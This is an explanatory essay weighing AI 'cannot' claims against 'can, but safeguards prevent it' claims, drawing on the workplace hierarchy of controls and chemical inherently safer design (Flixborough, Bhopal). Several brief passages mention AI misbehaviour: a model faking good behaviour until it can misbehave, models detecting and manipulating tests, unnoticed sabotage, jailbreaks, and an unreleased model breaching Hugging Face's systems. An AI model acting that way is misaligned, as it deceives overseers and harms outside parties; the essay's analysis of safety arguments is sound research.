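# The hierarchy of controls and inherent safety as precedents for ranking AI safety claims

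## The claims being compared and the argument for ranking them

Companies that build advanced AI models publish their reasons for thinking a new model is safe enough to release. Many of those reasons concern a short list of extreme harms, such as the making of a biological weapon. A company can say that the model lacks the knowledge or skill to help anyone make such a weapon, or that the model could help but safeguards (filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, limits on who gets access) stop it from doing so. If either claim is true, nobody gets the weapon from the model, but the first claim sounds firmer.

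Older safety fields have a similar, well-developed preference. Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures in the hierarchy of controls, which runs from elimination through substitution, engineering controls and administrative controls down to personal protective equipment. Chemical engineers use the term inherently safer design for design that avoids or reduces a hazard instead of adding equipment or procedures to contain it. Nuclear engineers use a related term, inherent safety characteristic, for safety achieved by eliminating one specified hazard through the choice of materials and design. If those fields are right to prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it, and if a missing capability is a removed hazard, then there seems to be an argument by precedent for ranking "cannot" above "can, but". Both conditions are substantial assumptions, and their terms need fixed definitions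 before anyone can test them.

### Hazard, risk, control and safety case

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a drum of toxic solvent or, on the view discussed here, a model's ability to talk a novice through making a toxin. Risk combines how likely a hazard is to cause harm with how severe the harm would be, so the same drum poses less risk in a locked store than in an unventilated workshop. A control is any measure that removes a hazard, such as replacing the solvent with soapy water, or reduces the risk from it, such as handing out respirators while the solvent stays in use.

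Engineers in many industries present this reasoning in a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an argument, laid out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting ("frontier" AI being the most capable general-purpose systems). They divide a safety case into four parts: objectives to meet, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. What counts as safe enough is far from settled. Their illustrative objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, mention a probability of 0.1% over the period of a deployment, also as an illustration.

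The formal practice of writing safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and has since spread to industries including aviation, rail and petrochemicals. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. In the engineering tradition, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, people identify the hazards, then assess, control and monitor the risk from each, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and document all of this in the safety case.

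They think that much work on AI safety cases has skipped the earlier steps. They say developers tend to call a model safe because tests at deployment found no problem, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, with testing as only one step. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the reason: developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them in advance. Its example of a safety case claim is that a model cannot perform some harmful task.

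### Three kinds of claim

The usual way of sorting AI safety claims goes back to Clymer and colleagues, who asked what a developer could say to justify deploying a system that might cause a catastrophe. They explain their categories with a robber and a diamond. Perhaps the robber will not steal the diamond because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. Perhaps the robber is a capable adult, but in jail. Or the robber is capable and at large, and simply does not steal. The infant stands for an inability argument, the jail for a control argument and the honest robber for a trustworthiness argument. (They add a category called deference, where credible AI advisors vouch for the system, which does not bear on the ranking.)

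An inability claim is the claim that a model lacks the capability to cause a given harm, even with its restrictions removed. Clymer and colleagues want the model to be too weak to be dangerous even if its developer released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and someone ran it without restrictions on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still know a great deal about them, and anyone who removes the refusals can get that knowledge. Evidence for an inability claim therefore has to come from elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do by prompting, tools or further training.

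A safeguard claim is the claim that measures such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or access limits prevent a capable model from causing a given harm. This is roughly what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, but "safeguard" is the better label here because "control" has a much wider meaning in safety engineering. In their example, a model could develop a weapon of mass destruction if it had unrestricted access to the internet, but monitoring systems prevent it from doing so.

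The argument for such a claim has the same structure as an inability argument but also takes the model's surroundings into account. The developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model pursue the best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, then tries to show that the measures in place would stop them. Unlike an inability argument, this one also requires the developer to keep the weights secure, since a thief could run the model without any of the measures.

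A propensity claim is the claim that a model would not tend to cause a given harm, though it may be able to. This covers most of what Clymer and colleagues mean by trustworthiness, but the two don't match exactly. They count resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what it would otherwise refuse) as part of trustworthiness, while refusal training is on the list of safeguards.

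Clymer and colleagues order inability, control and trustworthiness by when they expect developers to rely on them, rather than from best to worst. They expect developers to rely mostly on inability while systems are weak, then on control, then on trustworthiness. They grade strength separately, and call an argument "strong" if it could bring catastrophic risk below an acceptable level without help from other arguments. Inability arguments based on capability tests and control arguments both get that grade, because a developer can demonstrate a wide margin. For example, the early language model GPT-2 was nowhere near causing a catastrophe, and GPT-4 appeared to be far from able to copy its own weights out of the company's servers. They give a grade of "moderate" to one of their main templates for a trustworthiness argument, that a system is not just pretending to behave well until it has a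 chance to misbehave.

Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments "weak" on scalability, against "moderate" to "strong" for control, because a system able to automate half of a large economy's cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. These grades are the judgement of four researchers, not a measurement. Still, the people who set up the categories did not grade "cannot" above "can, but" for strength. Anyone who wants that ranking has to find support for it elsewhere, and the hierarchy of controls is an obvious place to look.

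### What developers' thresholds do with an inability finding

Company policy already treats the two claims differently, whatever their strength. Most leading developers publish a safety framework, an organisation-wide plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, lists twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds capability thresholds among their common elements. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and call for new mitigations (the industry's usual word for controls). A developer can carry on more or less as before until its model reaches the threshold, when it has to add mitigations and show that they work.

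Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, lists three earlier versions, the first from May 2024. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them. The levels for deliberate misuse cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. Others cover AI systems that speed up AI research. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which identify significant risks at a lower level of ability.

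Google first assesses what it calls inherent risk, the risk a model would pose without mitigations. The term is unrelated to inherently safer design. Testers measure the model against the levels, with added tools and computing power where appropriate, to approximate what others might build with it. If it reaches none of them, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to the harm. This is an inability finding, and it stands until a later version is materially more capable.

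A model that reaches a misuse level must meet more requirements. Google must judge that its deployment mitigations have reduced the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with them in place, to an acceptable level. It must also protect the model's weights to a recommended standard, or explain why some other level of security is adequate or why the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. At a critical level, the residual-risk assessment also requires a safety case. In judging the risk, Google also considers factors that have little to do with the safeguards, including how widely it is deploying the model and whether other companies already offer similarly capable models with few mitigations, in which case its own release may add little risk.

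Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) follows this layout. It assesses the model against the capability levels in each domain, then has a separate part on the coverage of misuse safeguards and their resistance to attack.

Google applies some mitigations throughout a model's life, including to models below the levels, and sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. For the tracked level on AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), Google will also accept a judgement that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that the harm would require.

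An inability finding exempts the developer from the residual-risk assessment and, at the critical levels, from writing a safety case, while a finding that safeguards are effective is just one item on the longer list of requirements and exempts the developer from none of them. The company may think that inability findings are more trustworthy, or it may simply see no point in guarding against a capability the model lacks.

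### Inability first, then something else

Buhl and colleagues predicted in 2024 that early safety cases for frontier AI would probably rely on inability arguments. Developers already tested for dangerous capabilities, and the published reports on new models arguably made inability arguments implicitly. Buhl and colleagues expected the main focus to shift in the long run because, if capabilities kept growing, systems would cross the thresholds and developers would have to argue that the dangerous capabilities would not lead to unacceptable harm. They were uneasy about this shift because the methods for supporting the other kinds of argument were immature and the stakes would be higher by the time developers needed them.

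The leading developers have largely made the switch, at least in biology and cybersecurity. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development too. In June 2025 OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and the company responded with stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls. In August 2026 it determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after that finding and after another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing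 AI models. The High and Critical rules may therefore change.

Anthropic, another leading developer, has made the same shift in its successive policies. An earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to be deployed if its capabilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. In the July 2026 edition, the plan for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons consists of safeguards that the company says it will maintain or improve. They include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, access controls, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic adds that it cannot make guarantees against attackers who keep adapting.

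Anthropic nearly restates Buhl and colleagues' prediction when it discusses sabotage by the AI systems themselves. It says the case for safety may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations" and, as the risk gets harder to rule out, will probably combine restrictions and monitoring with evidence about abilities and propensities. The company declines to guarantee success here either, this time because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

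Developers still make inability claims, though, because thresholds come in tiers and a model past one can be short of the next. Anthropic separates help with known weapons from the ability to stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists who could design a new one. A developer can therefore make a safeguard claim about known weapons and an inability claim about new ones for the same model at the same time.

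Some inability claims have also become narrower. Anthropic would like a developer to show, among other things, that its models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which in the policy generally means unnoticed sabotage. Whether sabotage goes unnoticed depends partly on monitoring, so this claim rests on outside controls as well as the model's own limits, and is weaker than the one Clymer and colleagues had in mind.

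### The argument in five premises

No published work seems to make the whole argument from the hierarchy of controls to a ranking of AI safety claims, though parts of it appear separately in safety engineering and in writing about AI. This section reconstructs the argument by setting out what a person would have to believe to get from safety engineering to the conclusion that "the model cannot do it" is a stronger claim than "the model can, but safeguards prevent it".

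1. The hierarchy of controls ranks measures by how dependably they protect people.
2. A missing capability is an eliminated hazard, and a safeguard is one of the lower controls.
3. A developer can show that a capability is absent as firmly as an engineer can show that a hazardous substance is absent from a plant.
4. The absence lasts.
5. A claim that reports a higher control is a stronger claim than one that reports a lower control.

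Premise 1 is only about the older fields, so its truth doesn't depend on anything about AI. It is the claim that the hierarchy ranks controls by dependability, rather than, for instance, just giving a sensible order in which to consider them. Premise 2 applies this ranking to AI. It has two parts, and someone could accept one without the other. They might agree that an output filter is like a machine guard but doubt that a skill a model never learned is like a solvent that a factory stopped buying.

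Premises 3 and 4 are about knowledge and time. A plant manager who says the solvent is gone can show an inspector the storeroom and the purchasing records, and the solvent will not return unless someone orders more. The argument holds only if the developer is in a comparable position, both on the day of testing and for as long as anyone can use the model.

The hierarchy ranks what people do about hazards, but developers, regulators and the public mostly have to judge statements about what has been done. A ranking of measures gives a ranking of those statements only if premise 5, or something like it, holds.

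The first two premises alone support the weaker conclusion that people are better protected while a model really lacks the capability than when safeguards surround a capable model. This conclusion compares two situations, but a company deciding what to put in a safety case, or a regulator reading one, has to compare two claims on the available evidence. That comparison also requires the other three premises.

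## The hierarchy of controls in workplace safety

According to Premise 1, the hierarchy of controls ranks measures by how dependably they protect people. Safety specialists describe it this way, and there is decent evidence for part of the ranking. The evidence is thinnest for the top of the ranking, which the argument about AI models relies on most.

### One hazard at five levels

Suppose somebody occasionally has to replace the lamps in a warehouse, and the hazard is that they hang eight metres above the floor.

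Elimination removes the hazard. The owner could hang the lamps on winches and lower them to the floor, so that nobody has to leave the ground. Ground-level work is a common example of elimination, and it appears in Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell's 2026 review of research on safety measures, *What is a safety ‘control’?* Sometimes elimination means dropping the task. *The Hierarchy of Controls*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, opens with a chemical plant worker who gets splashed while taking a sample. The investigators look into training, protective equipment and the sampling station, but nobody asks whether the worker needed to take the sample.

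Substitution replaces the source of the hazard with something less dangerous. The usual examples are chemical, such as printing with plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink. Substitution is harder to apply to work at height, where the nearest equivalent is to hang the lamps at three metres instead of eight, so that a fall does less damage.

Engineering controls leave the hazard in place but keep it away from people. Here, one could be a permanent walkway with guardrails beside the lamps.

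Administrative controls change the way people work. The owner could train the staff, restrict who may go up, or require a signed permit for each job.

Personal protective equipment is the gear a worker wears, in this case a harness with a line clipped to an anchor. The harness stops a fall early but does not prevent one from starting.

An employer can use several of these at once and often has to.

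### Why the order runs this way

The levels differ in how much people have to get right once the measure is in place. If the lamps come down to the floor, even a tired or careless worker cannot fall from a height. A guardrail works without anyone thinking about it, as long as nobody removes it. Training works if the worker remembers it. A harness works only if the worker puts it on properly and clips it to something solid on every trip.

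Rare lapses add up over many trips. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker goes up 200 times a year and clips on their harness 99 times out of 100. On average, two trips a year are unprotected, and if the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 87%. A guardrail avoids this risk because it doesn't depend on the worker remembering anything.

The US government's research institute for workplace safety, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), states in its *Hierarchy of Controls* that the top three levels are more effective because they work "without significant human interaction", while the other two take continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. Jensen's *Hierarchies of Hazard Control* explains that administrative methods have a lower priority because they ultimately depend on people, whom safety specialists normally consider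 less reliable than engineering.

The same reasoning applies within a level. NIOSH thinks the best engineering controls need very little action from the user and prevent the user from tampering with them. An extractor fan that starts with the machine is therefore better than one the user has to switch on separately.

How much a safety measure depends on people is a better guide to its reliability than its level in the hierarchy. Raheemy and colleagues describe a newer category, direct control, which can include measures from different levels and which one of them, Hallowell, helped to develop. A direct control must target a source of energy large enough to kill or seriously injure, work when people install, check and use it properly, and keep working when somebody makes an unrelated mistake. Fall-protection systems that limit how far a worker can drop meet this test, although a harness normally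 sits on the bottom level of the hierarchy. A harness protects a worker who slips while clipped on, but not one who forgot to clip on.

NIOSH calls the hierarchy a "preferred order of action based on general effectiveness". The order therefore allows exceptions, and it is meant to help people choose what to do, preferably while the workplace is still being designed. Elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to fit into an existing process but the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. An owner planning a warehouse can order lamps on winches, whereas an owner with forty lamps already bolted to the ceiling would need building work to make the same change. NIOSH started an initiative to bring safety decisions into design, and Manuele (2008), in *Prevention Through Design*, reported hopes that it would shift safety practice towards the upper levels of the hierarchy.

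The hierarchy ranks controls, not statements about safety, so the argument about AI needs premise 5. If one contractor tells a client that its crews are safe because there are guardrails, and another says the same because everyone wears a harness, the client has a reason to prefer the guardrails but still has to check that they are there and would hold.

### Where the order came from

The idea behind the hierarchy is older than its five levels. *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985), an Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress, finds it in the commentary to a 1938 American standard on protective equipment, which called it "obviously better to remove the hazard, when this is possible". For granite cutting, the committee preferred an exhaust system that drew the dust away to a mask for the cutter. NIOSH would now call the exhaust system an engineering control,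 because the stone still gives off dust, so removing the hazard had a broader meaning in 1938 than elimination has today.

In 1955 the National Safety Council, a private American organisation, published one of the earliest formal versions of the hierarchy in the third edition of its *Accident Prevention Manual*. It listed three steps in what the manual called an order of effectiveness and preference. The employer should first eliminate the hazard from the machine, method, material or plant structure. If that was not feasible, the employer should guard the hazard at its source, and if guarding was not feasible either, give the operator protective equipment. A later edition added training between guarding and protective equipment.

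Meanwhile the standards committees were strengthening their wording on respirators, the masks and breathing devices that protect workers from contaminated air. Their 1959 standard said respirators should supplement other methods, not replace them. The 1969 standard made keeping the air clean the primary objective, to be achieved by engineering controls as far as feasible. The new federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), copied that paragraph word for word into its first rules in 1971, which made it law. The paragraph listed substitution of less toxic materials as an example of an engineering control, along with enclosure and ventilation. None of these early versions made substitution a separate level.

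The injury researcher William Haddon held that injuries happen when energy reaches a body that cannot withstand it. In 1973 he set out ten ways to intervene, ordered from the energy's source to the person. In the warehouse, an 80-kilogram worker standing eight metres up would gain about 6,300 joules in a fall to the ground. Haddon's first strategy is never to build up the energy, which here means keeping the worker on the ground. The second is to build up less of it, for example by working at three metres, where the figure is about 2,400 joules. The next six are to prevent the release, slow it, separate people from the energy by distance, separate them from it with a barrier, soften the surface they hit, and make the body tougher. The last two are emergency response and long-term care.

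Several later writers credit Haddon with shaping the modern hierarchies, and Jensen says that Haddon's first strategy, preventing the hazard from coming into being, has become the preferred one worldwide. The 1955 manual had already put elimination at the top, though, so Haddon gave a theory for the order but did not invent it. His ten strategies also look more like stages in time than a ranking by effectiveness. Raheemy and colleagues favour the energy approach but say it fits some newer risks poorly, including AI, where controls act on information, decisions and workflows instead of hazardous energy.

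Product safety has its own three-step order, set out in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which two international standards bodies publish for people who write product standards. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for use, such as warnings and instructions. Inherently safe design is closely related to the chemical industry's inherently safer design. The same reasoning supports the three-step order. A blade too short to reach a finger requires no action from the user, a guard works until somebody takes it off, and a warning works only if people read and follow it.

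Nix (2011), in *Understanding the Hierarchy of Controls*, combines the product and workplace orders into five levels: inherently safe design, engineering controls, information for use, administrative controls and protective equipment. An arrow marked "Effectiveness" runs alongside them. Nix also says that less rigid approaches to reducing risk are equally effective. The American National Standards Institute has used a six-level list with warnings just above administrative controls.

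### A ranking made by consensus

So many versions invite the suspicion that nobody measured anything. R. L. Barnett made that charge in *On the safety hierarchy and hierarchy of controls*, published in 2020. According to Raheemy and colleagues, Barnett analysed 66 publications dating back to 1952, found 21 different versions of the hierarchy, and concluded that such hierarchies generally lack a scientific foundation. Their authors had arrived at them by consensus or speculation, and had offered no research to justify the order of the levels. (Elsewhere in their review Raheemy and colleagues put the number of versions at more than 66, which looks like a confusion with the number of publications.)

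They agree with Barnett. They found no agreed definition of a control in the literature, and no validated way to sort controls or judge whether a control is good enough. For example, one scheme classes a permit-to-work, like the signed permit in the warehouse, as an administrative "paper barrier", another classes it as a lesser safeguard, and a third leaves it out. They want researchers either to validate the hierarchy by comparing how well its levels work, or to build a new model on scientific evidence.

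Jensen objects that the list was made by sorting the ways of reducing risk into categories and then assuming that the categories must run from most to least effective. Jensen would keep three priorities in order (eliminate the hazard, use engineering controls, use administrative methods) and drop any ranking inside them. Protective equipment would then rank equally with training and warnings. For example, a sign on the door of a dangerously noisy room telling people to wear ear protection is useful, but it protects nobody unless the employer also supplies the ear protection, teaches people to use it and enforces the rule. Because the sign and the ear protection depend on each other, ranking the sign higher makes little sense.

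Professional bodies still support the hierarchy. Johnson (2024), presenting a white paper from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, describes it as integral to assessing and managing risk and to designing out hazards, and offers several models of it to suit different organisations. *PPE and the Hierarchy of Controls* (American Society of Safety Professionals, 2024) assumes that any safety professional would rather eliminate a hazard than rely on protective equipment, but criticises some practitioners for applying the hierarchy in reverse.

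The defenders' best reply to Barnett is that experience is a kind of evidence. The committees consisted largely of people who had watched controls work and fail. In 1985, long before Barnett's survey, the Office of Technology Assessment cited that experience when it called the hierarchy "a well-founded and protective concept". The committees' agreement doesn't show that their order is right, though it may be. The dispute over respirators in the early 1980s produced better evidence, because money was at stake and both sides had to argue from what happened in factories.

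### Respirators and ventilation

An employer with toxic dust in the air can ventilate the workshop or hand out respirators. The hierarchy favours ventilation, but respirators are usually cheaper. According to OSHA estimates collected by the Office of Technology Assessment, meeting the lead standard would cost a group of industries nearly $130 million a year with engineering controls, and about $78 million if OSHA allowed respirators instead. For a proposed asbestos limit of 0.5 fibres per cubic centimetre, the figures were $134 million and $54 million. OSHA could not estimate in either case how much respirators would slow workers down.

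In February 1983 OSHA announced that it was reviewing its preference for engineering controls and asked for comments. It received 132. Nearly all the employers and trade associations wanted the freedom to choose among controls, and the unions objected strongly to any change. NIOSH and the two American associations of industrial hygienists (specialists in workplace exposures) supported the existing preference. In earlier hearings nearly every specialist, whoever employed them, had agreed that engineering controls were better, though many argued that the rule should not apply to their own workplaces.

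The evidence against protective equipment came mostly from workplaces. Hearing protectors reduced noise at work by only about a third as much as they did in the laboratory. More than a third of OSHA's citations under its health standards were for violations of the rules for respirator programmes. When inspectors measured too much of a contaminant in workers' air, they found violations of the respirator rules in 40 to 70 percent of cases. One consultant who had reviewed hundreds of companies reported never having seen respirators used properly outside the very largest corporations.

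Protective equipment is also hard to check. Instruments can measure the air in a ventilated room, but a manager can't easily test how well a respirator works on somebody's face, or watch each worker clean it and put it on. People tend to follow the rules while someone is watching, so an inspector who sees respirators in use learns little about whether workers wear them on other days.

Another argument for ranking ventilation above respirators was that an employer who relies mainly on ventilation can keep respirators in reserve in case it fails, while an employer who already relies on respirators has no further control to fall back on.

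This is good evidence that ventilation usually protects people better than respirators. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that a few employers, usually large ones with sophisticated safety programmes, had sometimes controlled a hazard successfully with respirators, and that ventilation stops working when the fan stops. The ranking describes what tends to happen in ordinary companies, and a very well-run lower control can match a higher one. The evidence compares only engineering controls with protective equipment, so it has no bearing on elimination.

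### What the accident studies found

The best test of the wider ranking is *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. It includes 100 studies of 120 interventions, found in a search up to July 2015. Sixteen of the studies were randomised trials, 30 compared groups with and without the intervention, before and after it was introduced, and 54 tracked injuries over time. Nearly 32 million people took part in the interventions where individuals were counted, but all except about 300,000 of them came from two evaluations of national measures.

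Dyreborg and colleagues found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, particularly when the change did not depend on a "decision-to-use" at the workplace. A guardrail has this advantage over a harness, which protects workers only if they wear it. Programmes that combined several measures had moderate to strong effects, especially when they included engineering controls. Legislation and enforcement had smaller effects, but these could still matter a great deal because they reach so many people. The reviewers concluded that their results agreed with the hierarchy.

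Measures that work through individual behaviour did worse. Many of the results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a lower figure means fewer injuries among the people who got the intervention. A programme of classes, safety training and coaching to prevent back injuries among 4,000 US postal workers had no detectable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.11 (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.37). Training young workers to use box cutters had an odds ratio of 0.91, but the interval of 0.39 to 2.12 is too wide to show whether the training helped. Driver training for Swedish telephone repair workers did better, with an odds ratio of 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) over two years.

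One of the largest effects came from a programme that changed supervisors' practices. In a factory trial with about 190 workers and 18 supervisors in each group, it reduced minor injuries, with an odds ratio of 0.25 (0.11 to 0.58). Other studies of similar programmes had much weaker results, and overall the reviewers saw only limited evidence for an effect between little and moderate. Still, the trial shows that a measure that depends entirely on people can work very well in a particular factory, so the hierarchy should not be read as a law.

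The review acknowledges its weaknesses. It rated only about a third of the studies as high quality, it could not check for publication bias (the tendency of studies that find an effect to be published more often), and the measures were too varied to combine in a single calculation. It called the evidence on some measures, including administrative controls and safety campaigns, limited or insufficient, so the lower levels rank low partly because they lack good studies. It also counted accidents, including acute poisoning, but not diseases that develop over years, so it cannot settle the old argument about dust and respirators, although its findings point the same way.

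### Elimination against the next level down

Dyreborg and colleagues count elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so removing hazardous substances falls in the same category as machine guards and walkways. In the warehouse, the winches and the guardrail would both belong to that category, and training would belong to another. The review is good evidence for the distinction between changing the workplace and changing how people behave in it, but it doesn't test whether removing a hazard works better than guarding against it.

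The argument about AI depends on that comparison. An output filter that runs on every request, with no decision by the user, seems at first sight more like a guardrail than a harness. If the likeness holds, a model that lacks a dangerous skill and a model behind such a filter are both on the well-supported side of the line, and the accident studies give no reason to rank one above the other.

The case for putting elimination first is mostly logical. NIOSH prefers it "because no exposure can occur", which is true by definition. Nobody can breathe in a solvent that is not in the building. Elimination can still go wrong if the hazard has not really gone, or if the change introduces a new one. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a change that introduced a new hazard. Industry replaced petroleum naphtha, a flammable solvent, with carbon tetrachloride, which turned out to be toxic. Some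 of the chemicals that then replaced carbon tetrachloride came under suspicion too.

That was substitution. Jensen would move it down among the engineering controls and leave elimination alone at the top, partly because a substitute can be far safer than the original or only slightly safer. But elimination can have side effects too. Putting the warehouse lamps on winches removes the risk of an eight-metre fall, but it also leaves a heavy lamp hanging from a cable above people's heads, so the owner will probably want a rule against standing under it.

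## Inherently safer design in chemical plants

Chemical engineers make a fuller case than workplace safety specialists for removing a hazard instead of guarding against it. The case grew out of several large accidents in the 1970s.

On 1 June 1974, a temporary pipe gave way at a chemical works near Flixborough in eastern England. Workers had fitted it about two months earlier to bypass a cracked reactor. Cyclohexane, a flammable liquid that the plant processed hot and under pressure, escaped as a vapour cloud and exploded, killing 28 people and injuring 36 others. The leak was so large because the process required a great deal of cyclohexane in circulation, as only a small share of it reacted on each pass through the reactors.

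Trevor Kletz, a senior safety adviser at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, gave a lecture in 1977 called "What you don't have, can't leak". He asked why plants stored such large quantities of flammable and toxic material, and whether they needed to run at such high temperatures and pressures. He wanted engineers to remove hazards where they could, before designing equipment and procedures to manage the rest. *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, treats this lecture as the first full statement of the idea. Kletz called it "intrinsically safer" design. The word later became "inherently" because electrical engineers already used "intrinsically safe" for a class of equipment.

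### Four ways to shrink a hazard

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, groups the methods into four strategies.

Minimising means having less of the dangerous material. A company might replace a reactor that makes several tonnes of product in one batch with a much smaller one that runs continuously and makes the same amount over a day.

Substitution means replacing something dangerous with something less dangerous. A paint maker that switches from a flammable solvent to water no longer has that solvent on site to catch fire.

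Moderating means keeping the same material but in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions. A plant can keep ammonia liquid by pressurising it or chilling it to about −33°C. If a pressurised tank leaks, much of the ammonia turns to gas at once, whereas the chilled liquid forms a pool that boils away more slowly. The center also counts siting a plant far from other people as moderation, although distance doesn't change the ammonia or how it is stored.

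Simplifying a plant means removing complexity that gives people chances to make mistakes. For example, if two tanks hold chemicals that react violently with each other and the pipe between them isn't needed, engineers can remove the pipe so that nobody can mix the chemicals by opening the wrong valve.

The center adds a condition that is important to the argument about AI. A process is inherently safer only if the reduction in the hazard is "permanent and inseparable" from it. If a company has a 50-tonne tank and makes a rule never to put more than 20 tonnes in it, a process safety engineer would call that rule a procedure. Buying a 20-tonne tank instead sets the same maximum, but workers cannot exceed it through carelessness. By this standard, chilled ammonia is a doubtful example of inherently safer design, because the tank stays cold only while the refrigeration works.

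### Inherent, passive, active, procedural

Process engineers rank ways of controlling a hazard as inherent, passive, active and procedural, in that order. The inherent tier roughly covers elimination and substitution in the workplace hierarchy of controls. The passive and active tiers together cover its engineering controls, and the procedural tier resembles its administrative controls.

For a tank of flammable solvent, the inherent option is to replace the solvent with water. A passive option is a dike, a low wall around the tank that holds a spill by its shape alone. An active option must detect a problem and respond, like a control system that stops the flow before the tank overflows or a sprinkler that puts out a fire. The procedural option is to train an operator to watch the level and shut the feed by hand.

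The National Research Council considers inherent and passive measures generally the most robust because they need the least monitoring and interaction to work. The reasoning is the same as in workplace safety, and in both fields it does not distinguish the top tier from the one below. A dike, which is a passive measure, needs no more attention than an inherent measure such as eliminating a solvent.

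The council's second argument concerns the size of the worst accident. Any control can make the worst accident less likely, but an inherently safer process can also set an absolute limit on how much a site could release, and this limit can be lower than the worst case at a plant that relies on the other tiers. If a site has two tonnes of a toxic chemical, it cannot release more than two tonnes, even if pipes break, alarms fail and operators are absent.

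In a hypothetical comparison, one plant holds 40 tonnes of a hazardous chemical behind excellent safeguards, and its engineers estimate a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of losing all of it. Another holds two tonnes behind poorer safeguards, with an estimated 1 in 5,000 chance each year of losing all of it. Both have an expected loss of 0.4 kilograms a year, so they are equally safe by that measure. But the first plant's figure depends on the 1 in 100,000 estimate, which nobody can check by watching the plant for a few years. If that estimate is a hundred times too low, the neighbours face a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a 40-tonne release. The second plant's estimate could be just as wrong, but the plant could release at most two tonnes, and an inspector can confirm that by looking at the tank.

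This is the best reason in any of the older fields for ranking removal of a hazard above protection against it. It also explains why an AI system's lack of a dangerous capability might be worth more than a safeguard with the same estimated failure rate, if someone can check that the capability is absent about as easily as they can check the size of a tank.

The boundary between the inherent and passive tiers is not always clear. Some engineers would call a reactor inherently safer if its walls are strong enough to contain a runaway reaction. Others would call it passive, because the high pressure still occurs and the walls only contain it.

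### Bhopal and the tank

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The tank contained methyl isocyanate, or MIC, a very toxic liquid that boils at about 39°C and reacts with water. The reaction heated the tank, and about 40 tonnes of MIC and its reaction products escaped over the city, killing thousands of people.

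The plant had what engineers call defence in depth, several layers of protection meant to ensure that one failure does not lead to harm. It had a refrigeration unit to keep the tank cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping vapour and a flare to burn it. Managers had shut down the refrigeration months before. The flare could not be used because a section of its pipe was missing, and the release was too large for the scrubber.

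If three safety layers each work nine times out of ten and fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. The layers at Bhopal did not fail independently, because one badly run plant was responsible for maintaining all of them.

Kletz pointed out that the MIC in the tank was an intermediate, which the plant made in one step and used up in the next, so storing it was convenient but not essential. A plant could instead feed the MIC straight into the next step.

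Figures from Union Carbide's sister plant at Institute, West Virginia, show the scale of the difference. According to the National Research Council, that plant at one point made 40 million pounds of MIC a year. If it ran all year round, that is roughly two tonnes an hour, or 35 kilograms a minute. Suppose the pipe to the next step held one minute's flow and broke, and the operators took ten minutes to stop production. About 385 kilograms would escape, around 1% of the 40 tonnes that escaped at Bhopal. Production would have to continue for about 19 hours after the break to release 40 tonnes.

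A leak of 385 kilograms of MIC could still kill people nearby. Removing the tank makes the plant much less dependent on how well its remaining safeguards work, but it still needs them, because a person or an automatic system has to stop production when the pipe breaks.

Carbaryl, the insecticide that both the Bhopal and Institute plants made using MIC, could also be made without it. From 1961 to 1977, the Institute plant reacted phosgene with 1-naphthol and then added methylamine. From 1978 it used the same three ingredients in a different order, combining the phosgene with the methylamine first, which gives MIC, and then adding the naphthol.

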